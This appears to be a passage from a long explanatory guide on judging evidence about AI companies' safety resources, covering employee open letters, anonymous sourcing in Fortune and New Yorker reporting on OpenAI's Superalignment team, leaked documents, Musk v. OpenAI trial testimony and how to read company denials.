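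A detail is useful as evidence when somebody could show that it's false. The company can search its records for a request for 400 chips in March, so the speaker takes a risk by mentioning the number. She takes almost no risk by mentioning the laugh, since only the vice president can deny it and he would probably deny it anyway. Readers should give weight to the number even if they can't see the records, because the company can see them and has a strong reason to publish a correction if the number is wrong. Kim's presentation is also a detail the company could check.

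Some details are easy to confirm but have little to do with the claim. Anyone can look up OpenAI's safety reports, and finding 12 that Robinson worked on would confirm that he had the job, but not that the company was careless. A long list of correct dates and job titles can make an unverified claim next to it seem better supported than it is.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. Hubinger's 10 per cent is his personal estimate, though it looks like a measurement. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who became chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Nobody can test such predictions, as The News International pointed out, and neither figure is evidence about a safety budget.

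Dismissing a witness for being vague would also be a mistake, since confidentiality may have kept Leike from saying what share of compute his team received. A journalist can still ask him questions that involve no technical secrets, such as whether the team put its requests in writing, who turned them down, and how many planned experiments never ran. His answers would give OpenAI specific claims to confirm or deny.

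## Judging open letters signed by groups of employees

A company can punish a lone critic to deter others, but it can hardly fire several hundred employees for signing the same letter. Group letters therefore attract people who would never criticise their employer alone, including current staff. Readers can also look up what the named signers do at work. The text gets some checking before publication, because someone who knows that a sentence is false can refuse to sign until the drafters change it.

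Joint letters lose detail. Every signer has to accept every sentence, so the wording tends towards what the most cautious signer will accept. Suppose a researcher's team asked for 500 chips and got 100. To include those numbers, she would have to persuade colleagues who never saw the request to vouch for them, and the numbers might also identify her, so she would probably settle for a vaguer claim.

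The signers are also not separate witnesses. If forty people sign a paragraph, a few of them wrote it and the rest approved it, perhaps because each saw the same thing at work, or perhaps because a friend they trust sent them the link.

### "A Right to Warn"

The best-known letter from AI company staff is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

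| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

None of the current OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, but most of the former ones did. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses only twelve days earlier, which may have helped them sign openly. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which shows that they found its requests reasonable, but their endorsement isn't testimony about what happens inside either company.

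The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise such concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

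They also asserted that AI companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stop staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity. The signers knew about the agreements firsthand, and outsiders could check the claims about the law.

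The letter makes no claim about how much staff or compute safety teams get, and every sentence of it could be true of a company that gave half its compute to safety. The signers came closest when they complained that they could take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", but they wrote "may be", so they did not assert that any company was failing.

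Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, made a claim about resources at about the same time, but in his own posts. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it had not done so, which led several researchers to leave. He may well have been right, but the letter's other twelve signatories did not sign that statement, so it is one person's testimony rather than thirteen people's.

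Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI defended its safety record and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and safety leaders. Both the hotline and the committee, which was then a week old, are channels inside the company, whereas the signers wanted one that also reached regulators and independent experts.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton complained that the signers did not connect their general worries to any product or policy decision. The one specific complaint he found came from Kokotajlo, who told the New York Times of a belief among some staff that Microsoft had put a new, inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. Microsoft denied this. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

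Newton's complaint is a bit unfair to the signers, who were asking for permission to give the details he wanted. But they could have said more without revealing secrets, for example how many of them had raised a concern with managers and how many had received an answer. Newton is right that the letter contains almost no information about whether OpenAI starved its safety teams.

### The 2025 letter and court brief

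In April 2025, groups of former OpenAI employees twice challenged the company's plan to restructure, which would have ended its nonprofit parent's control of the business. First, twelve asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than twenty outside experts published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the plan, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

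The open letter was about control of OpenAI, not its budget. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists six safeguards that the letter's signers thought the plan would weaken or remove. They include the priority of the mission over profit, the cap on investors' returns, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. A board that puts the mission first might give safety teams more compute, but that is a prediction about future budgets, and the list gives no figures for past ones.

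Inside knowledge also mattered less here than it would for a claim about staff or compute. The argument rested largely on OpenAI's legal documents and public commitments, which a law professor can read as well as a former researcher can. The accusation in the brief depends more on inside knowledge, because only the employees can testify to why they joined.

OpenAI said the plan would strengthen the nonprofit and compared the new structure to Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". The group behind the letter replied that none of its nine former OpenAI employees worked there. Both a signer's current employer and a company's remarks about it are worth checking.

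Adding up the signatures on these documents counts some people more than once. Current and former OpenAI staff account for 32 signatures, with 11 on "A Right to Warn", 12 on the brief and 9 on the 2025 letter. But five people signed both of the 2025 documents, and two of them, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also signed "A Right to Warn". So the 32 signatures came from at most 25 people, and perhaps fewer, since some people who signed anonymously in 2024 may have signed by name in 2025.

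### Staff letters of 2026

The staff letters of 2026 were much larger, and the biggest were about military uses of AI and the speed of its development. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused. The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google and about half anonymous, and described all the signers as verified current employees. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

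The letter also claimed that the Pentagon was "negotiating with Google and OpenAI" to get them to agree to what Anthropic had refused. Few employees take part in such talks, and the organisers said they worked for neither company. Most signers probably knew about the negotiations from the news, from colleagues or from the letter itself. Their signatures are good evidence that hundreds of employees objected to these uses of AI, but almost no evidence about what the Pentagon was asking for. The deal OpenAI made with the Pentagon soon afterwards is much better evidence of negotiations than the 900 signatures.

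In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) attributes that count to the organisers, who had a reason to report a large number.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, had even more signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording careful and slightly vague. The count rose as people kept signing. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July with 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191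 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224 a day later, and Simon Willison later quoted 1,324.

Many of the letter's signers were well placed to know about safety resources, including Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Executives would not have signed a text accusing their own companies of starving safety teams, so the absence of that complaint is not evidence either way about whether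 the teams have enough.

The wording was also broad enough for people with very different opinions to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some signers left on the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, who had left OpenAI and was now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Jacob Coxon and the chief executive of Anthropic both signed, but six weeks later Coxon resigned from the company and accused it of acting irresponsibly.

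### The 747 signatures for Sam Altman

In November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, nearly all of the company's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned. PYMNTS reported that Monday that more than 500 of the 770 employees had signed. By the end of the day 747 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97 per cent of staff, a far larger share than has signed any other letter from AI company employees.

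Many employees who signed the letter supporting Altman had money at stake, so their signatures may not reflect only confidence in him. Investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) wrote that without Altman the deal was "as good as dead". Newton later wrote that most staff evidently preferred working at a conventional start-up, whose prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars.

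Ilya Sutskever's signature is the hardest to read as confidence in Altman. He had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and then voted to fire him. In court in May 2026, he confirmed writing the memo and said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati had also documented Altman's conduct before she signed, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. Both apparently concluded that losing Altman would by then do more damage than keeping him.

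Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, did not sign. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not require the new board to be independent, and that he said there was pressure to sign. OpenAI dismissed him the following April, so he had a grievance when he described this. But his account is easy to believe, because once 747 people had signed, the other 23 were conspicuous and might soon be working for the man they had declined to support.

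Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of the employees who wanted Altman back signed the letter, and that 90 per cent of the others also signed, for money, for fear of the company's collapse or because everyone around them was signing. An employee who wanted him back would then be only 1.1 times as likely to sign as one who did not (0.99 ÷ 0.90). Even if 22 per cent of the staff did not want him back, 97 per cent of all staff would still have signed. A refusal to sign would be much stronger evidence of an employee's view, because those who did not want him back would be ten times as likely to refuse as those who did.

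The signers may still have been sincere. Many of them probably admired Altman and would have followed him to Microsoft, but he returned within days, so nobody had to carry out the threat. The letter also isn't evidence that safety staff were content with their budget. It was about who should run the company, so a member of the Superalignment team could have signed it in November and complained about chips in May without contradicting herself.

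### How to read a signature count

Suppose 300 employees of an AI company sign a letter stating that its safety teams get less than 2 per cent of its compute. A reader can use the questions below to work out how much evidence the signatures provide. The answers are invented for this example.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many people could have signed? | 3,000 |
| How many did? | 300 |
| How many of the signers work on safety? | 40 |
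| How many signers have seen a figure for the safety teams' share? | 12 |
| How did those people learn it? | Ten saw the same slide at a meeting; two run the software that assigns chips |

The 300 signatures rest on two sources, the slide and the software, or on only one if whoever made the slide got the number from the two people who run the software. People who repeat a shared source support a claim much less than people who found out separately. A letter from six managers who had each requested chips for a different project would get less attention but would be far better evidence.

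A letter's signature count is hard to interpret without the number of people who could have signed, which organisers seldom publish. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so the 191 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day are less than 0.2 per cent of its staff, though most of the others don't work on AI and many may never have seen the letter. At OpenAI the number of signers rose from 330 to 394. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after the company dismissed them in autumn 2026, gives the later figure. Only four current OpenAI employees signed "A Right to Warn", about half a per cent of the 770 who had worked there the previous November. But criticising an employer is much riskier than signing a text it has endorsed, so a low share of signers on a critical letter is weak evidence that the rest disagreed.

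Job titles give a rough idea of how many signers work on safety. Many signers of "Pacing the Frontier" gave only "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't show what they work on, and others gave no title. The signers also include a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. They are unlikely to know how much compute a safety team gets. The recruiter might be an excellent source on staffing, though, because recruiters know which teams are allowed to hire and which posts have stayed empty for months.

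The share of anonymous signatures gives a hint of how risky signing seemed. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier", or 24 per cent, withheld their names, even though senior executives had signed. Some may have feared strangers online more than their managers. About half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", which put pressure on their own employers, were anonymous, as were all four current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn". Anonymous signatures add to the count, but readers can't look up those signers' jobs to judge whether they could have known the facts.

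The hardest thing for outsiders to determine is whether the signers learned something independently, because they all sign the same text. Individual comments help with this. Seventy of the first 1,134 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" added a public comment, and those comments showed disagreements that the agreed wording had hidden. If the staff of an AI company ever sign a letter about a shortage of chips, it would help if each signer added what she asked for, what she got and how she knows.

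## Checking leaked documents and anonymous sources

Nearly everything the public knows about the size of the Superalignment team's compute share comes from two groups of unnamed people. About six spoke to Kahn at Fortune in May 2024, and four spoke to The New Yorker for an April 2026 article. Readers can look up the job of someone who signs a letter, but for these sources they have to rely on the reporters' checks.

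### How reporters test a source

Reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are. The New York Times, which treats anonymity as a last resort, also requires at least one editor to know the source's identity.

Reporters first confirm that the source is who she says she is and had access to what she describes. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* invites current and former OpenAI staff to write in over an encrypted app, using a phone or computer that isn't their employer's. Because anyone can answer such an invitation, a careful reporter might ask the source for a payslip or an internal message, then check with one of her colleagues that she was on the team during the months she describes.

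The next step is to ask how the source knows what she claims. The Associated Press tells its reporters to use anonymous material only if it is "information and not opinion or speculation", is vital to the story and isn't available on other terms. The source must also be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. The Reuters handbook says "the weakest sources are those whose names we cannot publish" and adds that reliability declines as the source gets further from the event. A researcher who opened the page showing her team's chips is therefore likely to be a more reliable source than her friend on another team who heard about it at lunch.

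The Associated Press also normally requires more than one source when the sourcing is anonymous. A second source helps only if they learned the information independently of the first. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Ronan Farrow, who wrote the New Yorker article with Andrew Marantz, describes getting nearly a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals about damaging rumours about Altman's private life. Many people in the industry repeated the rumours as common knowledge. Farrow could have reported that a dozen sources agreed, but he spent months on the claims, found no evidence for them, and concluded that Altman's rivals were spreading them.

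Reporters ask sources for documents, which can settle questions that memory can't. Finally, they put each claim to the company in enough detail for it to answer.

### Fortune's investigation, claim by claim

Kahn's article appeared four days after Leike's posts and the end of the team. The events were fresh in his sources' memories, and many of them had a recent grievance. They had presumably read Leike's posts, so their agreement with him is less independent than it would have been a week earlier.

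The article makes several claims, and they don't all have the same support.

| Claim | Whom Kahn attributes it to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | All the sources | The actual share |
| Managers routinely refused requests for extra chips | The sources as a group | How many requests, how large, and whether other teams did better |
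| McGrew passed on the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions | The sources as a group | How the sources knew who had decided |
| Access to compute got worse after November 2023 | Five sources, with one disagreeing | Figures for before and after |
| The shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas | One source | Which experiments never ran |

The first claim is the strongest, partly because it is so imprecise. Team members knew roughly how much compute they were using but may have had only a vague idea of OpenAI's total. If a researcher thought her team had 2 per cent but had overestimated the total by a factor of two, the true share was 4 per cent, still far below 20. She would have to have overestimated the total by a factor of ten for the claim to be wrong.

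The claim about who made the decisions is less certain. Anyone who heard the refusals from McGrew knew firsthand that he delivered them. But unless one of Kahn's sources sat in management meetings, they probably learned of Murati's involvement from someone else.

One source disagreed with the other five and said the compute shortage had troubled the team from the beginning. That account makes OpenAI look worse on its pledge, but it also weakens the suspicion that managers cut the team's compute to punish Sutskever for voting to fire Altman. The disagreement suggests that the sources hadn't agreed on a story beforehand, and Kahn's decision to print it is a good sign about the rest of the article.

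Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Those who feared for their jobs were probably current staff, whose knowledge would have been up to date. The fear about equity was also reasonable, given OpenAI's exit papers. But anonymity also protects the reputations of people who exaggerate.

Kahn cites no document for the team's allocation. He also doesn't report whether OpenAI refused compute requests from the teams building new models just as often, so readers can't tell whether it neglected safety or was short of compute overall. The team did have enough compute to finish some work, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The article therefore supports the claim that OpenAI gave the team much less than a fifth, but doesn't establish how much less or why.

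### The New Yorker's investigation

Farrow and Marantz worked on a far larger scale, spending more than a year on the article, interviewing over a hundred people and speaking with Altman more than a dozen times, including the final fact check. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes their passages on the Superalignment team at length.

Four people who "worked on or closely with the team" said it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, a figure missing from Kahn's article. One researcher on the team added that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the percentage counts chips rather than computing power, the team's real share was even lower. But the remark comes from one person, and the article quoting it doesn't describe the chips other research teams used.

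The researchers also believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. That is an inference about motive, and OpenAI disputes it. Under the Associated Press rule, a reporter would have trouble printing it if the only sources were anonymous.

The most damaging detail is that when Leike complained to Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did, a senior executive who took part in compute decisions accepted that the team wasn't getting what OpenAI had promised. Her reply would also suggest that she didn't understand the pledge as back-loaded. On that reading, a total of 20 units over four years was realistic, and she could have answered that most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year.

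The passage doesn't identify who described the conversation. Leike is a likely source, since he spoke to the magazine on the record about other things and called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". He was there, but he was on one side of the argument and now works for a competitor. A message in which Murati gave the same account would be much better evidence.

thezvi also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, saying that the company's alignment team still exists and is among its largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. He works on that team, so he is well placed to know, though he also has an interest in defending it. He was writing in 2026 about a different team. He and the New Yorker's four sources could all be right.

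### Whether the two investigations share sources

Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may include some of the same people. Nobody outside the two publications knows the total, which could be anywhere from six, if all four also spoke to Kahn, to ten.

The team had about 25 members. If both publications had drawn their sources at random from those 25, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that they shared at least one. Overlap is more likely than that because reporters can speak only to people who are willing to talk. If only 12 people were willing, the chance rises to 97 per cent, and the expected number of shared sources is two. Some sources may have worked outside the team, which would make overlap less likely. A reasonable guess is that the two publications spoke to eight different people in total.

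Leike probably wasn't one of Kahn's six sources, because Kahn says five of them backed Leike's account and the sixth disputed when the trouble began. Leike could easily be one of the New Yorker's four sources.

Several sources can also repeat a number that came from one person. A team member knows how many chips her own team has, but to calculate a percentage she needs OpenAI's total, which she probably got from a manager or an internal presentation. If all four got the total from Leike, for example, their agreement on 1 to 2 per cent does little to confirm that total.

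"1% or 2%" had also appeared in Kahn's article two years earlier, when a source gave an example of how OpenAI might have put off most of the promised compute until the fourth year. That source may have picked the numbers because they matched what the team was getting, or people who had read the article may have later remembered the example as a fact. The first explanation seems more likely, since researchers who struggled for compute for months would remember roughly how much they had. Still, the New Yorker's article is best treated as a more precise version of testimony that was already partly public, which adds less than a separate confirmation would.

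### What a leaked document can prove

If someone leaked a page of OpenAI's compute budget for a quarter of 2024, with 1.5 per cent next to the Superalignment team's name, it would be better evidence of the team's share of compute than anything Kahn, Farrow and Marantz report. It would still raise several questions.

- **Is it authentic?** A reporter can compare its format and names with other internal papers, and ask a second person who received it at the time. She can also ask OpenAI, which would have every reason to expose a forgery. The exit papers that Vox obtained carried executives' signatures, which made them hard to disown.
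- **Is it complete?** The next page might list a shared pool of chips that the team could also use, or a note might explain that the percentage covers only one cluster.
- **Does it record a plan or an outcome?** A budget records a plan, and only a usage log would show what the team got.
- **Who selected it?** If the team's share ranged from 1.5 to 6 per cent over the year, an angry leaker would choose the worst quarter and a loyal one the best. Both pages would be genuine. Even a very large leak, such as the internal files that Frances Haugen copied at Facebook, contains only what one person chose to take.

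A leaked document may be unrepresentative, so reporters can ask for the ones from just before and after it. If a source shares the first-quarter budget but won't share the second-quarter one, they may be leaving out figures that weaken their claim.

### Memos written to make a case

According to Tech Brew, the documents behind the New Yorker article included memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Much of this material was not routine paperwork. Amodei left in 2020, three years before OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, so his notes can't show how much compute the team got.

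In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he prepared his 52-page main memo for OpenAI's independent directors after they asked him for screenshots. He already thought they should fire Altman. He believed most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he included them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

A memo built from selected messages can be accurate, but its length proves little. An executive who sends 20,000 messages a year and words one in 200 badly will send 100 that look bad in a screenshot. To judge the memo properly, a reader would want to see the messages Sutskever left out, or a similar collection about another chief executive.

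OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through the sources for his memo one claim at a time. The memo included a story about why Altman had left an earlier job. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, but he never checked it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people he named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". Asked about a safety review of one model, he said he had thought he knew the facts at the time but "knew it through secondhand knowledge". He called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

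Murati was often the memo's source, so it gave less independent support to her complaints than it appeared to. The directors who received it could have discovered this by asking Sutskever how he knew each of its claims.

Routine records, by contrast, are useful because they aren't written for the press and they cover good weeks as well as bad ones. For example, staff log chip use to keep the chips busy.

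| Kind of document | Why its author wrote it | Main weakness as evidence of safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| Log of chip use | To run the cluster | May not show which work counts as safety |
| Quarterly compute budget | To divide the chips | Records a plan |
| Email asking for chips | To get them | The writer may exaggerate the need |
| Private notes or a diary | To remember, or to think | One person's view, sometimes with future readers in mind |
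| Memo to the board | To persuade it | The author selected everything in it |

Official records can also be wrong, especially when someone expects outsiders to read them. The New Yorker reported a dispute over how Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, voted on the company's new structure. Notes from the time show him voting against it. But the minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might attract investigation. OpenAI produced the minutes and said several employees remembered him abstaining. Some of the same caution applies to numbers that a company prepares for regulators.

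### What the trial added

Some of these people appeared in court when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury's verdict in May was on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk by abandoning its charitable mission, so it didn't settle any question about how the company divided its chips.

The witness closest to the subject was Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that people at the company often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that the company became more focused on products over time, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI then dissolved her team. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that the company gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs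 there, but that Campbell saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

Her testimony is direct evidence about staff. OpenAI closed a second safety team, and someone who wanted to continue its work couldn't find a place to do so. She gave no figures in either account. OpenAI's lawyers asked her about compute only to establish that developing AI takes an enormous amount of it.

WIRED reported that Sutskever told the jury the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He had led the team and would have known what it was promised, but WIRED's account of his hour of testimony includes nothing about what it received. When a lawyer asked in the deposition why he had left OpenAI, he answered that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and the lawyer moved on to his shares. This is slight evidence that he didn't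 leave over a shortage of compute. But Kahn's sources said he had not helped direct the team since November 2023, so he may have known little about its worst months.

In video testimony reported in Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. This appears to be the incident Sutskever described second-hand in his memo. Her testimony is better evidence than the memo because Altman was speaking to her, but it concerns honesty and safety procedures, not staff or compute. If a lawyer had asked her whether she had called the compute pledge unrealistic, her answer could have settled the New Yorker's most damaging claim.

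Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents. The Verge (2026) lists the kinds that emerged in this one, including executives' emails and texts, and extracts from Brockman's diary. Quarterly compute budgets would be more useful than all of these for checking a claim about resources, but neither TechCrunch nor Piedmont Exedra mentions such budgets in its report on Campbell's testimony. A catalogue on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, summarizes each exhibit, so it is a sensible place to look for them.

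### What an oath and cross-examination add

A witness who deliberately lies under oath risks prosecution, while an anonymous source who lies to a reporter usually risks only losing the reporter's trust. The greater benefit of sworn testimony is that the other side can question the witness. Fortune could not make Kahn's sources answer questions from OpenAI's lawyers, but Sutskever had to, and that is how we know where his screenshots came from.

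Cross-examination also brings out a witness's interests. In the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to state the value of his OpenAI shares. At the trial, Sutskever put it at about $7 billion. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of that stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. Some of what he said helped Musk and some helped OpenAI. His criticism of Altman is easier to believe because he stood to lose money if OpenAI lost.

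It can also produce useful concessions. Under questioning, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own company. A reporter writing about OpenAI's failings might never have asked her to compare the two.

Witnesses can misremember even under oath. According to Piedmont Exedra's account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but Kahn and WIRED both say the team was disbanded in May 2024. Either she misremembered or the reporter conflated two events.

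Most people also learn about testimony from journalists, who choose what to report. Piedmont Exedra quoted Campbell as saying that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", while TechCrunch reported her acknowledging that building AGI probably required significant funding. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only one article would get an incomplete idea of what she had conceded. Reports about Sutskever also differed. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described him as collecting evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* described him as thinking about his concerns for about a year. It is worth checking the transcript when a claim depends on exact wording like this.

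### The press's own interests

Journalists are not neutral either. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and WIRED, has a licensing deal with OpenAI, as The New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, disclosed when he interviewed Farrow and Marantz. Vox Media announced its own licensing deal with OpenAI twelve days after Piper's first story on the exit agreements. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement since December 2023, and it published Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 while the case was under way.

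A publisher has a reason to be gentle with an AI company it has a deal with and harsh with one it is suing. The New Yorker's article ran against its owner's commercial interest, which counts slightly in its favour. A hostile story in the Times doesn't run against the paper's interest. It could still be true, but a reader should look harder at what the paper chose to leave out.

Personal ties, such as Casey Newton's to Anthropic through his fiancé, also matter, as do charitable ones. Vox has disclosed that an early investor in Anthropic has a foundation that helps fund Future Perfect, the section where Piper worked. Some donors who fund reporting on AI also fund work on AI safety, and they may prefer stories about companies that neglect it. AI companies can pay for coverage too. In 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, an online technology show, under a contract that promises it editorial independence.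 thezvi doubted that the show would stay independent, since it would report to OpenAI's head of lobbying. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic so that nobody could suspect him of bias.

These interests are more likely to affect which stories appear and how they are framed than to lead journalists to invent sources. thezvi, a severe critic of Altman with no reason to make excuses for him, thought the New Yorker article was mostly fair but sometimes arranged facts to look suspicious. The wish for a scoop probably distorts more stories than money does. "OpenAI never delivered" makes a better headline than "OpenAI's promise was ambiguous and its team was short of chips", though Kahn's article supports the second version just as well.

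### Inferring the sourcing from the wording

Careful publications choose these phrases deliberately. Farrow has said the first meeting to review the New Yorker article sentence by sentence took nearly eight hours. The table gives the usual meaning of some common wordings, though usage varies by publication.

| Wording | What it usually tells you | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "several people involved" and "contemporaneous documents" | First-hand witnesses and papers from the time | The New Yorker, on an abandoned plan to raise money from rival governments |
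| "worked on or closely with the team" | Direct access, at least to the team's side | The New Yorker, on the 1 to 2 per cent |
| "familiar with" the team's work | Anything from a member to someone a member confided in | Fortune, on its half-dozen sources |
| "briefed on the exchange" | The person wasn't in the room | The New Yorker, on a quarrel between Altman and the Amodeis |
| "believed" | An inference | The New Yorker, on why the team had worse chips |
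| No attribution | The publication is vouching for it | The New Yorker, on the 20 per cent commitment having "evaporated" |

Claims in the same article also deserve more or less confidence depending on how many sources support them. Kahn, for example, attributes one claim to "all the sources", another to "five sources" and a third to "the source".

The wording of a denial deserves the same attention. The New Yorker follows the claim that OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work with a note that the company "disputes" this, but it includes no denial after the figure of 1 to 2 per cent. The magazine's fact-checkers presumably asked about both, so the company may have had no better number that it was willing to give. Saying that one doesn't remember an event is different from denying it. The New Yorker wrote that Altman "doesn't remember" a confrontation with Amodei, and thezvi corrected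 this to say that he claims not to remember it, since only Altman can know.

Most of these signals are lost when other outlets retell a story. In Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent of the compute, "on the oldest hardware". The summary omits the four people behind the figure and the single researcher behind the hardware claim, who had said "most" of the compute, not all of it. Readers would have to go back to the New Yorker to learn that the two claims have different support.

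## Reading the company's reply

A company accused of denying its safety team staff or compute can look up what the team received, but its critics usually can't. If the records would clear the company, publishing one number could end the argument. A reply without that number is therefore evidence against the company, but only if a company that had done nothing wrong would have been less likely to give it.

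The table sorts companies' replies into seven types. It gives rough guesses at how often each type would follow a claim like the Superalignment team's, that a team received far less compute than promised. The guesses assume one main reply per claim, so each column adds up to 100 per cent.

| Reply | Real example | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | OpenAI to Kahn, May 2024 | 33% | 25% |
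| Thanks and a restated commitment | Altman and Brockman to Leike, May 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| A larger figure for a wider category | Microsoft on its responsible AI staff, 2023 | 12% | 8% |
| "The work continues in other teams" | OpenAI on the end of the Superalignment team, May 2024 | 10% | 10% |
| Criticism of the accuser's conduct | OpenAI on three researchers it had dismissed, October 2026 | 9% | 9% |
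| Bare denial | OpenAI in the same dispute | 9% | 17% |
| Denial with figures | Facebook to Frances Haugen, 2021 | 2% | 15% |

Only a denial with figures would change the odds much, since a company is about seven times as likely to give one if the claim is false as if it is true. Even then, the figures have to measure what the critic alleged, and Facebook's were totals for the whole company. The lack of such a denial is weak evidence for the claim on its own, because 98 per cent of companies would not give one if the claim were true, and 85 per cent would not if it were false.

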